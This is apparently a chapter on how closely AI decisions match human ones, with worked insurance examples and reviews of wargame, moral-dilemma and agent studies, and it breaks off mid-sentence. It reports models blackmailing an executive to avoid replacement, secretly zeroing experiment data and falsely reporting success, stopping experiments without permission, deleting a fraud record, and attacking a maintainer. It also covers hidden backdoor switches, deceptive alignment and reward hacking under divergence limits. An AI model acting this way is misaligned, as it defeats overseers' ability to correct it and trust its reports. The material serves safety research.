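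The reviewer also needs to know how often the decisions change by chance. Suppose the model processes 1,000 claims twice with its notes unchanged and decides 30 differently the second time. If rewording the notes changes 35 decisions, the rewording probably had no effect. If it changes 90, the wording matters, and the reviewer should find out whether the extra changes are mostly refusals.

For the other half of the test, the reviewer makes the model follow a different rule, such as refusing every claim above a certain sum, and has it write up its decisions in its usual style. The original detector then scores these letters and the model's ordinary ones. If the scores don't separate the two sets (an AUROC near 0.5), the detector doesn't respond to this change in decisions. Comparing the two sets works better than checking whether the model has become easier to distinguish from the clerks,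 because a detector that already scores 0.98 on that task has almost no room to improve.

| Does rewording change the decisions? | Does the detector notice changed decisions? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The style affects conduct, and the detector may give some warning of changes in conduct |
| Yes | No | The style affects conduct, but the detector can miss the result |
| No | Yes | The style has no effect on decisions, but part of the original score may come from decisions |
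| No | No | The score is no evidence about decisions, good or bad |

The last row is probably the most common result for a detector that counts punctuation. It doesn't clear the model, because a shared cause would produce the same result. To look for a shared cause, the reviewer has to give the same claims to versions of the model saved before and after each stage of post-training. If refusals and bullet points increase at the same stage, and refusals stay high when the model has to answer on a plain form, that stage probably caused both. Few vendors are likely to hand over these versions, but the reviewer can still compare the finished model's decisions with the clerks'.

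## Comparing decisions instead of wording

To compare decisions, the reviewer gives the clerks and the model the same claims and the same form, and keeps only the boxes they tick. Ticked boxes contain no wording, so any remaining difference is *behavioral divergence*, a difference in what the model decides or does rather than in how it writes.

The form keeps the model's style out of the results, but small changes to the form's own wording can change a model's answers. The reviewer also has to look at more than how often each side refuses.

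### Equal averages can hide different decisions

Suppose the clerks and the model decide the same 1,000 claims:

| Claims | Clerks refuse | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 800 small ones | 80 (10%) | 200 (25%) |
| 200 large ones | 120 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The model and the clerks both refuse 20% of claims, but the model refuses 25% of small claims and no large ones, while the clerks refuse 10% of small claims and 60% of large ones. The total variation distance between their decisions is therefore 0 when the reviewer ignores claim size, but 0.15 for small claims and 0.60 for large ones. Small claims make up 80% of the total, so the distance for size and decision together is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.24.

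The same approach works for moral choices. For example, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares how models and people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. It measures nine preferences separately, such as saving more lives rather than fewer, or pedestrians rather than passengers, so it can show that a model matches people on one preference but differs on another.

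The reviewer also needs a *human baseline*, which is how real people behave on the same task, including how much they differ from each other. If two experienced clerks agree on 85 claims out of 100, a model that agrees with each of them on 84 differs from them barely more than they differ from each other. But 84 is a bad result if the clerks agree with each other on 99.

Models can also be too consistent to match people. If 60% of clerks would pay a borderline claim and the model pays it every time, the model makes the majority's decision, but its distance from the clerks on that claim is 0.4. The insurer might welcome this consistency, since customers with identical claims get identical answers. But a model that misjudges one type of claim will misjudge it every time, while clerks tend to make different mistakes from one another.

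### Crisis simulations

Military planners have long used wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one with an unusually good human baseline of 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. After their first move, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia, and the teams had to plan a response. They could choose from 21 actions over the two moves.

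Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played the same game 80 times each per setup. Each model had to simulate a whole team and accurately model its human members' behavior, so the experiment tested imitation as well as judgment.

The human and simulated teams behaved broadly alike compared with random choices, which is an easy standard to beat. Agreement on individual actions was mixed, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model, came closest to the experts. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets.

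Even the matches between human and simulated teams are approximate. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates at which the two groups choose an action must differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant when about half the teams choose it.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing some simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' actions. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". This is a serious failure for an imitator, which has to act differently when it copies a different person. However, all three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

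*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared more recent models with people, though the people were students in US graduate programs. Groups of students played countries, companies and other organizations in four simulated crises, including one over Greenland and one over a wildfire. In each round, a group picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, got the same briefings and menus.

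In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what chance would predict, since picking at random from three to six options would produce a match 17% to 33% of the time. However, the second round had only 45 decisions, and two groups of students might not have agreed with each other much more often than that.

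All six models justified their actions mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, but the actions they chose became significantly more severe from the first round to the second. A reviewer who had read only the explanations could have missed this escalation. The students escalated too, so it wasn't unique to the models.

Behavior varied most widely in simulations without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, in 329 turns. Context mattered a great deal. On an escalation scale that runs to 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one.

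Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But real leaders risked losing cities, while the models were playing a game that had to have a winner. People playing the same game might also have used nuclear weapons freely and refused to concede. The simulation gives reason to keep these models away from nuclear decisions, but it can't show how much their decisions differ from those of human players.

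*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with the same limit. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. These rates are for models only, but the scenarios are public, so other researchers could put them to people.

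Jensen and colleagues measured choices more carefully than most, putting the options in a new random order each time and asking every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A single disagreement between a model and a person is therefore weak evidence, because the model might have agreed on the next run. Averages can also mislead. An average level of escalation would make Gemini 3.1 Pro look moderate, although it was both the model most likely to choose no escalation at all (58% of answers) and the most likely to use nuclear weapons (1.9%).

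The language of the prompt can also affect a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models a fixed history of nine rounds of rising tension and asks for one decision in the tenth, changing only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, its main finding is that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. An insurer that writes to customers in two languages should test its model in both.

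One older result suggests that a model closer to pure imitation may be more likely to escalate a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame study of five models in which GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated the most. Crises probably escalate more often in stories than in reality. If so, GPT-4-Base may have imitated people's writing about war quite well without acting as people in charge of a war would.

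### Moral dilemmas and the wording of the question

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The three human samples had 285, 474 and 491 people, and the first was representative of the US population.

People tend to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from their own action. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, and the models showed it more strongly. Some dilemmas asked, for example, whether to leave a job you hate but that helps a lot of people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time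 when it didn't. If the two versions were averaged, the models would simply seem more altruistic than people, at about 75% to 50%.

The models also leaned toward the answer "no". According to 404 Media, when the researchers asked about a behavior and then about its opposite, people's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. The human shift may be noise, since PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people showed neither bias in everyday dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues trace the models' biases to post-training.

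The insurer's reviewer could easily miss a bias like this. Suppose the clerks pay 60% of borderline claims however the form words the question. The model pays 50% when the form asks "Should we pay this claim?" and 70% when it asks "Should we refuse this claim?", because it tends to answer "no" to both. A vendor who tested both forms and reported the average would get 60%, the same as the clerks. But an insurer that used only the first form would refuse 50% of borderline claims, while the clerks would have refused 40%.

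For some models, much of this is an artifact of how the question is posed. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took the bias apart with 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. Huang asked whether a model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, sometimes printing "yes" before "no" and sometimes after. Let *d*₁ be how much more often the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it than when "no" does, with "yes" printed first. Let *d*₂ be the same difference with "no" printed first. Then

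effect of the word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2

effect of the position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

A model whose decisions depend only on the action scores 0 on both *d*₁ and *d*₂. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had a *d*₁ of −0.91, so it almost never endorsed an action when it had to say "yes" to do so. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, which puts *d*₂ at −0.49. The model favored a particular word and position, and had no measurable preference for rejecting actions.

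Other models, by contrast, had a bias that an ordinary check would have missed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, had a *d*₁ near zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied which letter stood for which answer, the model favored the affirmative answer to whatever question it got, with a pull of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In every configuration tested, at least one effect of this kind was clearly different from zero. The experiment doesn't settle how much of the earlier gap was an artifact, because it didn't compare models with people and its models are newer than those Cheung and colleagues used.

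*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the inaction bias separately, using 218 dilemmas that each come in two versions. For example, in one version a friend is waiting for your word to put down a badly injured deer, and in the other the friend will do it unless you stop them. Somebody who cares about the outcome should act in only one of the two versions. Eight models chose inaction in both versions for 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, and within each family the larger model did so less often.

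These rates are high because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across all the dilemmas they had written, the average would have been about 17% instead of 30%. In both versions, choosing inaction means answering "no", so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". The test also has no human group. The earlier work, which Lee and colleagues criticize for relying on only 13 paired dilemmas, did include people.

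A model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" can be a real problem even if it is an artifact of how the question is asked. The preference affects who gets paid if the insurer's form asks for one of those words, but it may never affect a customer if the model normally writes a letter. The reviewer should therefore test both the insurer's actual form and a reworded version before drawing conclusions about the model's judgment.

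Researchers can also measure the judgment from free text. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, then had a separate model record each one as a choice between the two courses of action. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. Recording only the choice removes the style, and no printed options influence the decision. Researchers should still check the recording model against a human reader.

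Refusals to answer should be counted separately. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions that people had answered in earlier studies. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and were then told to pick an option anyway. This makes the data complete, but when a model in an insurance office declines to decide a claim, somebody else has to handle it.

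### Measuring authorship and judgment together

Most studies measure either how a model writes or what it chooses, but *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) measured both. The study asked 30 people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, for yes-or-no judgments with short justifications, using 60 scenarios. A new group of 230 people then read some of these answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the judgment and the justification.

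The published version, *A moral Turing test* (2026), reports that the readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and davinci-002, and 71% when they came from people and davinci-003. Yet in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, the readers agreed with the answers from davinci-003, the easier model to detect, more often than with the human ones.

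Readers agreed less with answers they thought came from an AI, whether or not they had guessed the source correctly. This was still true when Garcia and colleagues disguised davinci-002's answers by shortening them and adding typos. Length, typos and words like "I" influenced readers' guesses about the author, but were not themselves associated with agreement. So if the insurer's managers rate the model's decisions, they should see those decisions in a form that hides who made them.

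The judgments themselves also differed. Both people and models were more likely to favor sacrificing one life to save several when the act was impersonal, such as diverting a runaway trolley, than when it meant pushing someone. This difference was 0.69 standard deviations for people, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary, and thirty runs of one model vary far less than the answers of thirty people. The small variation between davinci-003's runs probably explains much of its very large figure.

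Agreement is also a different thing from resemblance. Readers may prefer a judgment that few people would have made themselves.

### Agents that do harm

The most alarming decisions come from tests of *agents*, models that act through tools such as email or a code editor. In one scenario, a model about to be replaced can prevent its replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 91%. In 2026, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and several newer Claude models blackmailed the executive in 0% to 1% of runs, although some may have recognized the scenario as a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did so in 95% of runs.

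We can conclude that a 96% blackmail rate is inhuman without a careful human baseline, since most office workers who lose their jobs don't blackmail anyone. The baseline matters more when the rate is low. If 2% of people in the same position would resort to blackmail, a model that never does is slightly less human-like than one that does so in 2% of runs, but it is clearly better.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures and found agents that secretly altered code, helped conceal fraud, mislabeled transcripts, and coached people to disclose confidential information. In the code scenario, a model works as a research agent on an AI project and objects to a planned experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one case it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported that the run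 had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly.

Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. But many stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. It is hard to guess how human this is. An engineer with a strong objection might well pause an experiment and tell the team, but the only way to find out how many would is to put engineers in the same position.

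The bad conduct in the fraud scenario may resemble human conduct. GPT-5.5, working for the founder of a failing startup, deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder's personal account, though it refused to falsify the board minutes. Human assistants have done similar favors for their employers.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank models, because they designed the scenarios to produce failures and refined them on only some of the models. The rates are good evidence that certain failures occur, but they don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use or how much the models differ from people.

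A low rate can also have more than one cause. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

harmful-action rate = chance of reaching a decision × chance that the decision is harmful

A model that chooses harm in 5% of runs might reach a decision every time, or it might get lost in its emails in 90% of runs and choose harm in half of the rest. In the second case, it could become much more dangerous simply by getting better at its job. In the simulated offices that Jaipersaud and Creager built, most of the low rates arose because the model never reached a decision, and refusals accounted for less.

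Their experiment also bears on whether a model's choice on a form predicts its actions. They gave Qwen2.5-32B the same conflicts between a goal and a harm in several formats, from a single-letter answer to a mailbox it had to search. In the simple format, its single-letter choice predicted almost perfectly the action it then took with a tool. Adding a fictional story made it refuse more often but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from most to least risky. Responding with a tool instead of free text made it do harm more often, and having to discover the facts for itself made it do harm less often. So a form can help the reviewer find the riskiest claims, but the rate of harmful choices on the form may not match the rate of harmful actions at work. The experiment tested only one fairly small model, and others may behave differently.

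These results come from simulations, but Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident. A maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Some human programmers have probably reacted just as badly to a rejection, so even this case is weak evidence that agents behave differently from people.

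### Wording and decisions side by side

Few experiments measure both how detectable a model's wording is and how closely its decisions match people's, so some combinations of the two lack a good example.

| | Decides as people do | Decides differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording is detectable** | A partial example is GPT-3.5 in the wargame of Lamparth and colleagues. The simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious, but it chose 16 of 21 actions about as often as the experts. | davinci-003 in the study by Garcia and colleagues. Readers identified the source 71% of the time, and the model distinguished personal from impersonal dilemmas far more sharply than people did. |
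| **Wording is not detectable** | A gap. An example would need human-like text and human-like decisions from the same model on the same tasks. | One-word answers in the study by Cheung and colleagues. A single "no" looks the same whoever gives it, but the models leaned toward it more than people did. For longer texts, this is also a gap. |

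## Why an undetectable imitator can still diverge in rare decisions

Suppose a vendor produces a model that no detector can distinguish from the clerks it imitates, by either its letters or its decisions. The model could still do something terrible in a rare situation that no clerk would do. Total variation distance and AUROC weight each situation by how often it arises, so a very rare one barely affects either measure, however much is at stake.

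### Why rare situations barely affect the distance

Suppose one letter in 100,000 reports a broken boiler and mentions in passing that the flat still smells of gas. A clerk who reads this phones the customer at once, but the model pays for the boiler and does nothing about the gas. On every other letter, it makes the same decision as the clerks.

Total variation distance, the largest gap in probability between two distributions, also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between them (Han, 2021, *f-divergence, joint range, and statistical decision theory*). This second definition makes such cases easy to calculate. Let p(s) be the chance that situation s arises, and let H(a|s) and M(a|s) be the chances that the human and the model respond to it with act a.

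1. The chance that s arises and the human does a is p(s) × H(a|s). For the model it is p(s) × M(a|s), with the same p(s), because both face the same mix of situations.
2. The gap between the two is p(s) × |M(a|s) − H(a|s)|.
3. Adding up the gaps for every act in s and halving the total gives p(s) × TV(s), where TV(s) is the distance within that situation.
4. Adding up over all situations gives the overall distance:

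TV = Σ p(s) × TV(s)

The overall distance is therefore the average of the distances within each situation, weighted by how often each arises. The same formula gave 0.24 for the model that was too strict on small claims and too lenient on large ones. For the gas letters it gives 0.00001 × 1 + 0.99999 × 0 = 0.00001. Sadasivan and colleagues' cap then limits any detector that sees one letter and its outcome to an AUROC of at most 0.50001. Yet an insurer that handled a million claims a year this way would ignore about ten gas leaks.

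The formula holds only if the model and the clerks face the same mix of situations. In a long task, one early mistake can lead the model into situations that the clerks never faced, so their records don't cover them.

Prediction training gives rare situations just as little weight, because the quantity it reduces, KL(human‖model), is also an average over situations. Suppose the model gives the clerk's phone call a probability of one in a million. The divergence within the gas letters is then very large, at ln(1,000,000) or about 13.8 nats, but averaged over all letters it is only 0.00014 nats. The harmless difference between "hello" and "hi" came to 0.037 nats, more than 250 times as much, so training would do far more to correct the greeting.

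The reverse divergence, KL(model‖human), is infinite if no clerk would ever ignore the gas. But a reviewer can estimate it only from sampled letters, and a sample of a few thousand will probably contain no letters about gas.

### Scattered and coordinated errors

Many serious harms take several steps. Suppose an agent can empty the insurer's claims fund only by taking twenty wrong steps in a row, such as inventing a customer, approving the claim, changing the bank details and deleting the log. One model has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Another has a hidden switch that is on in one task out of 10,000 and makes the model take all twenty wrong steps. Assume the clerks never take any of these steps, and both models otherwise act as the clerks do.

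| | Scattered errors | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance over a whole task | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Best possible AUROC from one task | 0.59 | 0.50005 |
| Chance that all twenty steps go wrong | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |

The first model completes a task without a mistake with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, so its distance from the clerks is 0.18. The probability that it gets all twenty steps wrong, and so empties the fund, is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. The second model is about 1,800 times closer to the clerks but 10³⁶ times as likely to empty the fund, so a reviewer who chose between them by detection score would choose the wrong one.

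The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ holds only if the errors are independent, and real errors seldom are. A model that misreads a policy at the first step will probably act on the same misreading at the second. Most models therefore fall between the two columns, and we can't tell where from the distance alone.

Copies of a model can also go wrong at the same time. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong each day. If the chances are independent, about one copy goes wrong each day, and somebody can notice and fix the problem. If a single public event triggers all of them, none goes wrong for 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 do so together. A reviewer who tests a random copy on a random day has the same chance of catching the fault in both cases. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) includes a scenario of this kind from Christiano,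 in which many AI systems turn against their developers at about the same time, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

### Where a switch could come from

A dishonest developer could deliberately make an imitator diverge in rare decisions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to hide a backdoor in any model using a digital signature scheme. Without the developer's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original behave differently. An insurer can't rule out a backdoor like this by testing, so it has to trust the developer or supervise the training.

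A switch might also arise by accident. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with its own goal behaves well during training to avoid being modified, then defects once it believes the threat of modification has passed. Such a system could imitate people perfectly in every test.

Cohen and Hutter, who argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause extinction, reply that pure imitation training supplies no pressure toward a switch. They point out that the original argument concerned reinforcement learning, and they construct the version for imitators themselves in order to answer it. In this version, the network contains a part that works out what a human would do (the *subimitator*) and a scheming part (the *subagent*) that decides whether to pass the result on. Their answer has two parts:

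- The subagent would need to believe that it is in a lasting world where its parameters can change and where it will later be deployed. Nothing in its task teaches it this. It exists only because it helps with the current prediction, and for that it needs no view of what happens after the prediction is finished.
- During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's output every time. "A rock could do that", as Cohen and Hutter put it. Each training update adjusts the parameters to improve prediction, so training should gradually turn the subagent's parameters to some better use, whatever the subagent does.

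Cohen and Hutter call the second point "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. If the two parts share parameters, for example, training can't simply repurpose the subagent. Even then, they expect its scheming to fade, much as a network trained on both pictures and music would get worse at music if the music training stopped.

Cohen and Hutter also answer a stranger scenario from Christiano, who considers it possible but not likely. A very capable predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings outside our world are broadcasting its data and will one day insert well-timed mistakes to gain influence over us. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world at random from those worth influencing. A hypothesis that includes the same random choice but no beings is simpler and explains the data equally well, so a good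 predictor should give it more weight.

These replies make an elaborate, scheming switch seem unlikely in a pure imitator. They are less reassuring about the gas letters, where the model can go wrong without a hidden goal. It may have seen too few such letters to learn what a clerk does, in which case training pushes it only weakly toward the right act. The replies also don't cover the reinforcement learning that developers add afterward.

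### What reward training can do with an imitator's uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues identify two problems with relying on a penalty or limit on KL(new model‖imitator) to keep a reward-trained model safe.

A model can be close to an imitator of a human without being close to the human. Suppose a clerk never sends money to an unverified account, and the imitator sends it one time in 1,000. KL(clerk‖imitator) is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A new model that acts exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(new model‖clerk) is infinite. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't guarantee that two things close to a third are close to each other.

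Reward training can also make the bad act much more common. If sending the money earns a high reward, the new model can do it every time while diverging from the imitator by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. The limit on divergence was supposed to keep the model near human behavior, but because the imitator is slightly unsure what the clerk would do, an act that should have been forbidden carries only a finite penalty.

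The second problem arises in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose its data consist of letters written before 2030. The proof then works roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the clerks well. There is another program that makes the same predictions until 2030 and then predicts whatever earns the most reward.
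2. Both fit the data equally well, because no letter from 2030 has arrived yet.
3. The second program is longer, but only by the bits needed to describe the date, the reward and how to pursue it. Call this number Δ.
4. So when 2030 arrives, the predictor still gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its belief to the idea that the clerks now maximize reward.
5. A model that starts maximizing reward in 2030 therefore has a total divergence from the predictor of at most Δ × ln 2 nats, over the rest of its life.

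Any easily described event that has never happened before could replace the date. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693 nats, which is within the 1,000 nats that a limit of 0.001 nats per word allows over a million words. The model could imitate the clerks exactly until the event and use its whole allowance afterward. No test before the event would reveal anything, because the model would not yet differ from the clerks.

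More training data hardly helps. It includes some of the simple events that would otherwise be new, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that no dataset contains.

A limit on total variation distance would be even worse, and would fail even if the starting model were a perfect copy of the human. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, the only acts that become more probable are those the model estimates will earn the most reward. This is because moving 0.0001 of probability uses up the same amount of the limit whichever act receives it. Suppose the insurer rewards its model for saving money. The model could use the permitted change to refuse slightly more borderline claims,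 or to delete the records of the company's largest policies once in 10,000 tasks. If deletion saves the most, all of the permitted change goes to deletion. A KL limit would at least prevent this when the starting model gives deletion a probability of exactly zero. So the tiny difference between an almost undetectable model and a human could consist entirely of a higher probability of the worst available act.

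### The silent teacher

The ideal predictor is a mathematical construct that nobody can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behavior in a real model, the base version of the open language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent's divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

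With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the agent, as teacher, was silent, the student usually was too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5, so silence earned a reliable reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because once a conversation consists of blank lines, Mixtral predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent could stay silent only part of the time.

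GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher:

| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against plain Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget didn't make silence rarer, and with 20 nats silence became more common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

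The experiment used one old model and only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned poorly. The judge was also an old model. The theory predicts that the best-rewarded behavior will be simple for a predictor to model *because* it is the best-rewarded, but silence is simple for other reasons, so the experiment didn't test that step. The agents also didn't hide their behavior. Anybody can spot a teacher who never speaks, and 10 or 20 nats of evidence per conversation is plenty for a detector. The experiment is evidence that reward training amplifies simple, inhuman behavior that an imitator can't rule out, but it isn't an example of divergence that a detector would miss.

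### Large rewards for very small differences

A much smaller divergence can be enough if the reward is sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. It analyzes the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

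For a rare act with probability q under the starting model and a larger, but still small, probability α under the new one, the divergence is approximately

KL(new model‖starting model) ≈ α × ln(α/q)

Suppose the new model earns a reward of at least a million in one task out of 100,000, so α is 0.00001. This raises its average reward by about 10. The cost depends on how rare such rewards were before:

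- With a heavy tail, in which the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, q is 10⁻¹⁸. The divergence is 0.00001 × ln(10¹³), or about 0.0003 nats.
- With a light tail, in which the chance is e^(−t), q is e^(−1,000,000). The divergence is about 10 nats, more than 30,000 times as much.

With a heavy tail, the model can keep making the reward larger and the act rarer, so the average reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. True quality stays about where it began because the model behaves as before in nearly every task. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The reward from this hidden switch outweighs any penalty for the divergence, and the switch doesn't depend on any flaw in the imitation.

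An insurer could create these conditions by rewarding its model for money saved. A few very large claims can account for much of an insurer's costs, so the model might get as much reward from wrongly denying one as from improving thousands of ordinary decisions.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested, which are programs that score text according to what people are likely to prefer. They ran two fairly small models on tens of thousands of texts, some of them random, and most of the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. But they couldn't search every possible text, so they can't rule out better ones.

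Kwa and colleagues also proved that light-tailed errors lead to good results, but their proof assumes that the error is independent of true quality, which they think is probably false in practice. The theorem shows that harmful low-divergence models exist, but training may never find one. Limiting the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no extreme values for training to exploit. However, a cap on the insurer's reward would also teach the model to treat a ruinous loss like a large one.

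### An imitator that asks for help

In the gas example, the model went wrong because it acted when it didn't know what a clerk would do. Cohen and Hutter, working with Nanda on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks in such cases. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps a collection of possible models of the demonstrator and updates the probability of each whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
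2. It selects the most probable ones. A setting called α decides how many, with a smaller α letting in more.
3. It gives each act the *lowest* probability that any selected model gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one plausible model of the clerks gives a 90% chance that they pay a certain kind of claim, and another gives 60%. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each act, so it pays with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining 0.3. For a gas letter, one model may predict only a phone call and another only payment. The lowest probability for each act is then zero, so the imitator always asks.

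If the true demonstrator is among the selected models, this rule limits how much more likely a bad act can become, so the imitator can't have a switch that the demonstrator lacks. The imitator never chooses an act by itself more often than the demonstrator would, but when it asks, the demonstrator may choose the same act. The act's total probability is therefore at most the demonstrator's probability multiplied by 1 + θ, where θ is the chance of asking. Over a twenty-step task with a 1% chance of asking at each step, the factor is at most 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22. If the clerks would empty the fund in one task in a billion, the imitator would do so in at most about 1.22 tasks in a billion.

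Cohen and Hutter's main theorem extends this to an imitator that starts untrained and learns as it acts, in a world that never resets. Events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, and the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often. The guaranteed bounds are weak, though. With 1,000 steps, two possible actions, an α of 0.001, and an initial probability of 1% for the true model of the demonstrator, the theorem gives no meaningful bound on an event's probability unless the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below roughly e^(−1,700,000). The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the imitator won't do things the demonstrator would never do.

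In practice the imitator may do far better than its guarantee. Cohen and Hutter tested a small version that chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 recommendations (4%), and no client left.

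The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

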